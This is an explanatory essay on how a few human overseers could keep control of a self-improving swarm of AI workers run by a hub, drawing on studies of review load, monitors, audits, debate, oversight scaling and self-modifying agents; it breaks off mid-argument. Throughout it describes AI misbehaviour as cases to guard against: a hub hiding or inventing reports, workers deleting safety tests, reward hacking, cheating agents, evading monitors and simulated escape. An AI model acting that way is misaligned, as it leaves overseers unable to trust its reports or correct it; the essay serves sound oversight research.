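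Sumner checked the port mostly with tests. Bun's test suite makes over a million checks of how the program behaves. It is written in a different language from either version of the program, so he could run the same tests on both. He merged the port only when every test passed on every platform, and he made sure that the tests were actually running. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, or faults that the old version did not have. One came from a necessary step placed inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the program worked for developers but failed for users. In another case, the agents left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames the program could store from 8.4 million to 270,272.

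Tests can replace reading where someone has already specified what a program should do in a form a computer can check. Bun was a favourable case because the new program could be checked against the old one. Tests can't reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, or whether the goal was the right one. They also lose their value as evidence if the system under test can change them. Sumner reports that his agents skipped or deleted no tests. In the laboratory, one worker's task is to speed up the test suite, so a pass may only mean that the suite has become easier to pass.

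Sumner works for the company whose model he used, but outsiders could check part of his account. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This is good evidence that Anthropic had shipped the new version, but it doesn't show how well that version works. Overseers similarly need to be able to get evidence about a hub without relying on the party making the claim.

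### When reviewers fall behind

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole company for more than two years. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026, from 21 pull requests a month to 44. By then the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

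The shares in this table come from He and colleagues. The counts are those shares multiplied by 100 pull requests before the change and the corresponding 310 after it.

| Kind of review | Share before | Share after | Count before | Count after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
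| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A manager could truthfully report that human review had doubled without mentioning that increase. Much of the extra review was also cursory. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Towards the end of the study, the company began letting software approve some pull requests.

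He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and the share the company accepted fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, and a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. The study covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. The laboratory would probably have a harder time, because it could add workers in an afternoon but would still have only five overseers.

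Existing law doesn't settle how much review is enough. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act are a poor fit for systems designed to work largely on their own.

### A supervisor that can keep quiet

If the laboratory hired more overseers, they could read more, but still only what the hub chose to pass on. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this kind of dependence in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a *principal* employs an *agent* and pays a *supervisor* to watch it. The agent's output is the sum of its effort and its working conditions, which may be good or bad. The principal sees only the output, so an agent in good conditions can make less effort, produce the same amount as it would in bad conditions, and blame the conditions.

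The supervisor sometimes finds proof of what the conditions were. It can hide this proof by claiming to have found nothing, but it cannot forge any. An agent that has been slacking in good conditions would pay the supervisor to keep quiet. To prevent this, the principal must pay the supervisor at least as much for handing over the proof as the agent would pay to hide it. No bribe is then paid, but the reward makes supervision worth less to the principal than it would be if supervisors always reported what they found. The principal can also change the agent's pay so that the agent gains less from secrecy, but this weakens the agent's incentive to work hard.

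In the laboratory, the overseers are the principal, the hub is the supervisor and the workers are the agent. Suppose a worker deletes some slow safety tests and the hub notices. If training has rewarded the hub for finished tasks, the hub gains by staying silent, just as the worker does, so the worker doesn't need to bribe it. By Tirole's reasoning, the hub's designers would have to make the reward for reporting the deletion at least as large as what the hub loses when the task goes back as unfinished.

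The overseers are in a weaker position than Tirole's principal. Tirole's solution depends on proof that the supervisor cannot forge, but a hub's report is only text, so the hub can invent findings as well as hide them. A generous reward for reporting problems would encourage it to invent some. The hub also assigns the work, so it can avoid learning anything awkward by never asking the workers which tests they removed.

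### Monitors with the same blind spot

The overseers could have a second AI system watch the hub. This helps less if both systems come from the same base model, the general model that developers adapt for different roles. The two may then share blind spots because they learned from the same data, just as a hub and its workers may if they run on one model. A misleading explanation that convinces one system may also convince the other. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) adds that supervising models can be caught up in the same feedback loops as the agents they monitor. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it reports no experiments.

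Suppose each monitor misses 20% of faults. If two monitors missed faults independently, only 4% would get past both. Now suppose that half of the misses, or 10% of all faults, are invisible to every model built on the same base, and that the monitors miss the rest independently. The share of faults that gets past *k* monitors is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111ᵏ

Two monitors miss 11.1% of faults and three miss 10.1%. Adding more can't bring the figure below 10%, because the monitors share a blind spot. Adding an outside checker without that blind spot to the first two monitors would reduce the share missed to about 5.6%, even if the checker caught only half of the faults it looked for.

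Scientific publishing offers some indirect evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, with the help of 45 scientists. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper far more often than pairs of people did (20.9% overlap versus 3.4%). The overlap between a person and an AI reviewer was 5.1%. These figures measure only what reviewers noticed in common, but reviewers who notice the same things probably miss many of the same things too. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct.

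In the port of Bun, two agents reviewed every line of code. The author and both reviewers were versions of Claude. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious memory errors, so a model can find faults in work by a copy of itself. Most of the regressions, though, came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, and the author and reviewers may all have made the same mistake. Nobody gave the same code to human reviewers, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

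A supervising agent can also do well in one place and badly in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had an AI agent run an office vending machine, and later added a second agent as its "CEO". With this arrangement and better models, results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

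### What finished work does not reveal

In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) argues from 365 simulated team discussions that overseers need to look at how a swarm's agents produced their work, even when the work is good. Each team had five agents, nearly always running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a leader known to everyone, some had a hidden orchestrator, and some had no leader. The hidden orchestrator edited the discussion, and the other agents received its edits as policy updates from the system.

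In one task, the agents lived in an automated facility that made increasingly abusive demands and finally told them to choose someone to expel into the cold. In the other, they reviewed a software specification with three planted faults. They could speak to the group or write privately. Among teams with long ethical instructions, hidden orchestrators in the first task wrote privately in 44% of their actions, compared with 22% for known leaders and 11% for workers under a hidden orchestrator. Fukui combined private writing with counts of certain words into an index of "dissociation". Teams with a hidden orchestrator scored about one standard deviation higher on it than teams with a known leader. In the second task, all 125 teams given the faulty specification found at least one fault, whatever their structure. Fukui concludes that checking output can miss important differences in how teams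 work internally.

The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. It has one author and depends almost entirely on one model. Its central measures count keywords, so "dissociation" here describes a pattern in text and is not evidence of a mental state. Fukui registered the study's hypotheses before analysing any data, but after collecting all the data for the first task. The large difference in private writing was not among those hypotheses, and it may have arisen simply because the hidden orchestrators were told that the others could not directly see what they wrote. The perfect score in the second task is also less impressive than it looks, because when Fukui gave 60 teams a specification without faults, the keyword scoring still registered hits for all of them, though fewer on average.

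The experiment also hid the orchestrator from the workers, but not from people. This still matters to overseers, because a worker that doesn't know the orchestrator can edit its messages cannot report that one of its warnings is missing.

Overseers can look inside the swarm more directly by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If a worker writes that it will delete the slow tests to meet its target, an overseer or an automated monitor may be able to stop it in time. Researchers call such reasoning *monitorable* to the extent that a reader can use it to detect what the model is doing and why. In September 2026 OpenAI said that written reasoning had become less monitorable in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory that upgrades its workers could therefore be less able to detect what they are doing, even if its logs remain complete. This could happen without any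 attempt to deceive, for example if a more capable model needs to write down fewer steps. The overseers would have to test monitorability again with each new model.

### Records the hub cannot edit

Overseers can catch a hub that misreports by making unpredictable spot checks of its reports against records it can't change. The computers that carry the workers' messages and run their tools can make these records automatically and store them on a machine that neither the hub nor the workers can write to. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later alters an entry, the codes will no longer match, and overseers can detect this if they keep a copy of the latest code somewhere else.

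Such a chain reveals changes to old entries, but not messages that never entered the log. To detect those, the overseers can compare the number of messages sent with the number recorded. The logging software also has to stay outside the code that the workers may rewrite, so that their patches cannot change what it records. With these precautions, the logs provide proof that the supervisor cannot forge, as Tirole's model requires.

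Random audits make the logs manageable. If a fraction *f* of the workers' patches is bad and the overseers examine *n* patches chosen at random, the chance that they examine at least one bad patch is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The number of patches overseers need to sample to detect a common problem hardly depends on how many are installed. If 1% are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad patch. Five overseers who examine forty patches a day between them would get through 300 in eight working days, even if the workers were installing four thousand a day. Random audits are therefore good at revealing common problems but bad at finding rare ones. If only one of a day's four thousand patches is dangerous, forty random checks have a 1% chance of including it.

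Overseers can improve those odds by first reading the patches that could do the most damage, such as changes to the safety tests, the logs or the hub's own code. If forty of the day's patches are in this group, overseers can read every one. An ordinary program should sort the patches by which files they change, because the hub could keep some out of the group if it did the sorting. Audits also work only while the auditors can tell good work from bad, which becomes harder as the workers become more capable than the auditors.

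The overseers can test the hub's reports by planting harmless faults in the workers' output and counting how many appear in the evening summary. If the hub reports all of 60 randomly placed faults, the overseers can be about 95% confident that it omits fewer than 5% of faults of that kind. The result would mean little if the hub could recognise the planted faults and report only those.

Separate reporting lines give the overseers a second account to compare with the hub's. Bisconti and colleagues recommend varied sources of oversight, more than one path for observation, and a clear separation of authority among supervisors. In the laboratory, a model from a different developer could summarize the raw logs without seeing the hub's summary, and the overseers could focus on the points where the two differ. This model should report only to the overseers, and the hub should have no influence over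 its instructions or training.

A direct channel for the workers' objections would also help, but like any channel, it can carry more than the overseers have time to read. If each of the three thousand workers sent one objection a day, and each objection took two minutes to read, every overseer would have 20 hours of reading a day. The overseers would have to read a sample instead, and draw it themselves.

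## When the hub is more capable than its overseers

Even with every log and message and enough time to read them, the overseers could still approve a bad decision if the hub understood the work much better than they did. The *capability gap* is how far the hub exceeds its overseers at the task they are judging, and it varies from task to task. The laboratory's five overseers might easily tell whether an experiment stayed within its budget, but not whether it was worth running.

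### What a weaker judge can check

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A proof that took a mathematician years may take colleagues a few weeks to check, and a computer can check it in minutes if somebody has written it in a formal language. A good test suite makes software similarly easy to check. The overseers can compare two bills to find out whether the new model is a fifth cheaper to train, even if they don't understand how the workers saved the money. A large capability gap does little harm on tasks like these.

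Long-term strategy is much harder to check. Suppose the hub proposes to spend half of next year's computing budget on an untried way of training models. The overseers can check the arithmetic, but whether the plan is wise depends on experiments nobody has run. They will have to wait a year to see how it turns out, and even then they won't know how the alternatives would have gone. To judge the plan reliably in advance, they would need to be nearly as good at planning as the hub.

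In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "crisp" if experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, and "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement of them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists had time to correct that mistake, but a laboratory that wrongly concludes that its next model is safe may start using it before anyone discovers the error.

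The cost target in the overseers' instruction to the hub is precise, but the condition about the safety tests is vague and hard to judge because it concerns a kind of dangerous model that doesn't exist yet.

Checking each step of the hub's work wouldn't settle such questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI solutions that use a shortcut to reach the correct answer to a difficult science problem. For example, a model may find a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, when the problem's author wanted to test mathematical analysis. Every step is correct, so a checker looking for mistakes finds none. AI judges tended to miss these shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability.

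*Scalable oversight* refers to methods for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system, usually with help from other AI systems. The main methods are meant to replace a question the judge can't answer with smaller ones the judge can answer.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question. They take turns responding to each other for a fixed number of rounds, and then a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks a winner. If developers use debate for training, they reward the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so debaters do best by telling the truth.

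In the laboratory, the hub might claim that deleting forty slow tests has not weakened the safety suite. One debater defends the claim. The other names a deleted test and a fault that none of the remaining tests would catch. The overseers can settle this without understanding the whole suite by planting that fault in a model and running the remaining tests.

Without an opponent, the hub acts as what researchers call a consultant, a single model that argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters, when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human consultants caused many of their judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

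*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

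Debate therefore corrected more mistakes than it caused. But random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a laboratory could not rely on one such judge. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the final accuracy to 65.3%. In a larger pool of judges, judgments made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgments reached that level.

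Five overseers cannot judge every dispute among three thousand workers, so a laboratory would want AI to judge most of them. The results for AI judges were much less encouraging. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Letting AI judges discuss a case could make their judgments worse. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so variety among the judges helped them reach the right answer.

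The judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead saw a programming or logic problem with a stronger model's solution and had to decide whether it was correct. Adding a critic improved their verdicts in the three most capable of five model pairings, where they accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but overseers could test both conditions before relying on a debate. They could also stop after a single critique, since further rounds added no measurable benefit.

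Training puts more pressure on a judge than a one-off question does. A model that earns rewards by convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind observed this when they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions in front of the judge, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

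The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained using the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak as training continued. This finding is more useful, because developers have no answer key for a fuzzy task and so can't tell when to stop training.

This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. But a 150-word limit also excludes sound objections that take longer to explain.

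### Recursive assistance

Another approach is to give the overseers AI assistants and improve them in stages. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly. The person can answer harder questions with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. *Recursive reward modelling* applies the same idea to evaluation. Assistants help a person evaluate a system's work, and those evaluations provide the reward for training the next, more capable assistant.

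Overseers who want to know whether the safety tests have become weaker could split the work among three assistants. One could list the tests that changed, another could find the faults each had caught in the past, and a third could check whether the remaining tests still catch them. The overseers could verify all of this, but they would still have to decide how likely the next model is to have a fault unlike any in the records. Bowkis and colleagues make this objection to scalable oversight in general, arguing that splitting up a fuzzy task leaves some fuzzy parts and helps only if people can judge those parts better than the whole.

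They also see a problem in combining the answers. Suppose the overseers think there is a 20% chance that the next model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The workers then produce ten studies that find no sign of this, and each result is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would leave the chance at 11%. Overseers who treated the studies as independent would then underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 400, even if each study was correct on its own.

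Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse when AI systems do the research, because similar systems, like similar monitors, tend to make the same mistakes. Training also rewards work that human reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. The argument applies even to systems that have no hidden aims and sabotage nothing.

### A chain of overseers

A third approach places several overseers between the people and the most capable system. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly more capable. If that goes well, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on. The hope is that no overseer has to judge a system far more capable than itself.

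Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often this would succeed. They treated oversight as a contest and gave models Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one contest in eleven, or about 9%.

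A model can be good at hiding something and bad at finding it, so the researchers gave each model a separate rating for each role in every game. They compared these ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and proposed that the relation has three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game properly and its game rating stays flat. Above that level, the game rating rises in a straight line with general ability, then levels off once the model can't play any better.

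The slope of the middle stage matters most for a hub that keeps improving. Suppose the hub gains one point at hiding faults for every point of general ability, while its overseer gains only half a point at finding them. If both gain 200 points of general ability, the hub gains 200 points at hiding faults and the overseer gains only 100 at finding them, so the overseer falls behind.

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games. They used these slopes to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points stronger, given the best number of steps for each game.

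| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must identify a hidden opponent | The overseers | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | The judge; debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | The model hiding the fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | The overseer; the opponent hardly changes | 9.4% |

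Debate's 51.7% is far above the others but still close to no oversight at all, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. A better sign is that judges improved with general ability, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger models succeeded more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. They were no better at getting a working fault past the overseer.

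To find the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues divided the general gap into *n* equal parts. More steps make each contest easier, but the overseer has to win all of them, so the chances multiply. They calculated the product for every *n* from 1 to 20 and took the highest. The calculation is simple if both game ratings rise one point for every general point. Let Δ be the general gap and *A* the overseer's advantage, in rating points, over an equally capable opponent. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

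[1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ

With a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400 for the overseer, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two, 33% with four and 31% with six. Four steps work best, which means three intermediate overseers. If the overseer has no advantage, a single step is best but succeeds only 1% of the time. In this version of the model, intermediate overseers help only when the task favours the overseer.

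A chain of steps can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time and their failures are independent, all five succeed 59% of the time. Each step would have to succeed about 97.9% of the time for the whole chain to reach 90%. If the same weakness caused every failure, the steps would succeed or fail together, and the chain could succeed as much as 90% of the time. But the success rate may also fall as the systems become more capable. If the first step succeeds 90% of the time and the rate drops by five percentage points with each later step, the whole chain succeeds only 32% of the time.

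Engels and colleagues point out that the risk of losing control accumulates over successive generations of AI. If each new generation brings a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls below half at the seventh generation. This happens sooner if new generations arrive more often.

These figures are best read as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a forecast that the laboratory's chance is 9.4%. The researchers tested only single steps and multiplied the results to estimate chains, although in practice one step may affect the next. They told models to work against the overseer, and a model that acquired such aims in training may behave differently. The hidden faults were simpler than real ones, and a simulated escape is easier than a real one. Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what people like. The multiplication would still apply to any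 chain whose steps all have to succeed.

### Can the hub talk its overseers round?

People make the final decision in most of these schemes, but the hub may influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues and had paid time to prepare. The AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

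The systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. They wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and message length, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

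This gives overseers less reason to expect that they will notice when the hub is misleading them. The people in the study were paid survey participants talking about politics, while overseers can look things up, consult each other and take their time, and their job is to be suspicious. Overseers also deal with the hub every day. The effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but an overseer who approves a patch acts on what they believe at the time.

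Limiting length helped both here and in the debate training by Kenton and colleagues. The overseers could limit the hub to a fixed number of words and claims per decision, and require a record they can check for each claim. They could also decide, before reading the hub's case, what evidence would change their minds. Nobody has tested these precautions on people who oversee AI systems for a living.

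### Who checks the automated researchers?

The overseers can avoid some of this influence by judging work by fixed tests rather than arguments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults of AI models, including deception, inventing facts and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results.

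The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, the team had collected ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents were still much cheaper, at roughly $4 an hour each compared with the $150 an hour that the humans received.

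These results went through several checks. People chose the tests, a separate program scored each trained model, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the unseen test. An automated audit then tested the models in longer conversations. One monitor read the agents' code before each run to check that they had followed the rules, and another looked for cheating afterward. The code monitor and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating both ran on Opus 4.8, so they may have shared the agents' blind spots. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts.

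The checks were part of the team's own project, and two of its three members are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model. The team has published its code and tests, making it easier for outsiders to repeat the work on the open models.

In a further experiment, a weaker model worked on a stronger one, as it would in a chain of overseers. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result was 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that one generation can help align the next. But the experiment covered only one small step in capability (the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general index), and Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same audit, which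 people had chosen in advance.

Chen and colleagues limit their claim to faults that people already know how to measure. If a fault is new or very rare, the agents have no test to improve on. Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do well on measurable work, but warn about the fuzzy decisions around it, such as whether the ten faults are the right ones and whether a good audit score means a model is safe to use. A laboratory could therefore give its AI workers a lot of alignment research and keep those decisions for people, but the decisions will get harder as the models improve.

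The overseers can at least measure how well they make such decisions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are hard for most people but easy for a specialist. The overseers would judge the hub's answers with their usual help, and a specialist would then check their verdicts. They could do the same with finished research projects whose results the hub hasn't seen. Both tests need a known answer, so they can't measure the overseers' judgement on problems no human has solved.

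## What self-improvement does to control

Even if the overseers learn to judge one version of the hub well, the workers may replace it the following week. The overseers must then use their tests, logs and debates to judge a version that nobody has examined. How much control they lose depends on which parts of the system the workers can change and who decides whether to keep a change.

### Propose, test, keep, repeat

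In current self-improving systems, an agent proposes a change to its own program, a test scores the new version, the system keeps or discards it, and the process repeats. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools for running commands and editing files. The agent reads records of its attempts at programming tasks, picks one improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version then tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest versions get a further 140.

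The system archives every version that can still edit code and picks the next parent from the archive at random, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. A change that lowers the score can therefore lead to a better version later, as happened twice in the ancestry of the best agent.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had added a tool for editing single passages instead of whole files, and it had begun to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout. When the researchers moved the finished agent to a newer model, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the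 starting agent on that model.

In one comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. In another, the system always built on its latest version, so a single bad change held back every later version. Keeping old versions therefore helped performance. It also gave the researchers a record of every change and earlier versions to go back to.

### What the experimenters kept fixed

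The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents used a handwritten procedure, which they could not edit, to turn test records into a plan for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which rewrites the program. Because the meta agent is part of the program, it can also rewrite itself.

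This made the system better at improving. The researchers took meta agents that had developed while working on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a robot. They then gave them a new task, producing a program to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the typical result was a grader that agreed with human experts 62% of the time. The original meta agent typically produced no working grader. The experienced meta agents had learned to record which versions did well and why.

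However, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. After 200 rounds, systems that started with the experienced program scored 64% and those that started from scratch scored 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The table compares what agents could change in the two experiments with what they can change in the imagined laboratory.

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | The laboratory |
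|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and working methods | Agents can edit | Agents can edit | Workers can edit |
| Procedure for planning changes | Fixed | Agents can edit | Workers can edit |
| Rule for choosing which versions to build on | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments | Belongs to the hub, which workers can edit |
| Tests and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Workers can edit some of the tests |
| Underlying model | Fixed | Fixed | Workers train its replacement |

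In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Averaged over two tasks, these systems scored 0.49, compared with 0.43 for systems that chose parents at random and 0.53 for systems that used the researchers' handwritten rule. The differences may be due to chance, but they give no sign that keeping the rule under human control lowered performance.

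Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that present agents depend mostly on fixed loops designed by people, and that these loops limit how far the agents can adapt. The fixed loops are also the parts that overseers still control. Some systems already leave less room for inspection. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, so there is no natural pause for anyone to examine the new version.

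### A hub that approves its own replacement

In the laboratory, workers improve other workers, and the hub selects which changes to keep. Workers also improve the hub, so they can change the system that approves their changes.

Suppose the hub installs a patch only after two reviewing agents have approved it. A worker notices that patches shorter than twenty lines almost never cause trouble and proposes requiring only one review for them. The hub tests the proposal and adopts it after both reviewers approve. The next patch to the approval rule is eighteen lines long, so it needs only one review. Every version of the hub has followed its own rules, yet after a few such steps the hub may install changes that the first version would have rejected. If the overseers ask the latest version whether the approval process is still sound, it will judge the process by its current standard.

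The overseers could prevent this by keeping a copy of the original approval program on a machine the workers cannot reach, and requiring its approval for every change to the hub. This would slow improvement, because an old program will reject some good changes that it cannot assess. The overseers would also have to resist moving the boundary around what the workers can change whenever it became inconvenient. Zhang and colleagues note that every real system has some fixed boundary, but they describe moving it outwards to include the evaluation, and eventually the hardware, as a direction for future work.

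### Change only after proof

A stricter rule would let the hub change itself only when it can prove that the change is good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system, the Gödel machine, in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as the first concept of a problem solver that can rewrite all of its own code.

The Gödel machine starts with a goal, expressed as a quantity to maximise, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its environment and its own program. Part of the program searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that switching to the new program now will achieve more of the goal than continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later.

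This would stop the gradual loosening of the hub's approval rule, provided the goal covered what the overseers care about. But the proof covers only the stated goal. If the goal were cheap training and left out the safety tests, the machine could correctly prove that it should delete those tests. A machine that changes only when the change serves its current goal also has no reason to let the overseers give it a different goal, unless the current one allows for correction.

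In practice, hardly any useful change comes with a proof that it will help. Zhang and colleagues explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead, using the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained, and nobody can derive from axioms which it will do.

### The step that cannot be proved

A hub of this kind would have trouble approving a successor as capable as itself, even with unlimited time to search for proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors of its own design, which approve successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

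Suppose the hub proves things in a formal system *T*, and its successor will also use *T*. The successor will take an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. The hub cannot check these actions one by one, since the successor's purpose is to find actions the hub has not thought of. It needs a general argument:

1. If the successor takes an action, then *T* proves that the action is safe.
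2. If *T* proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, if the successor takes an action, it is safe.

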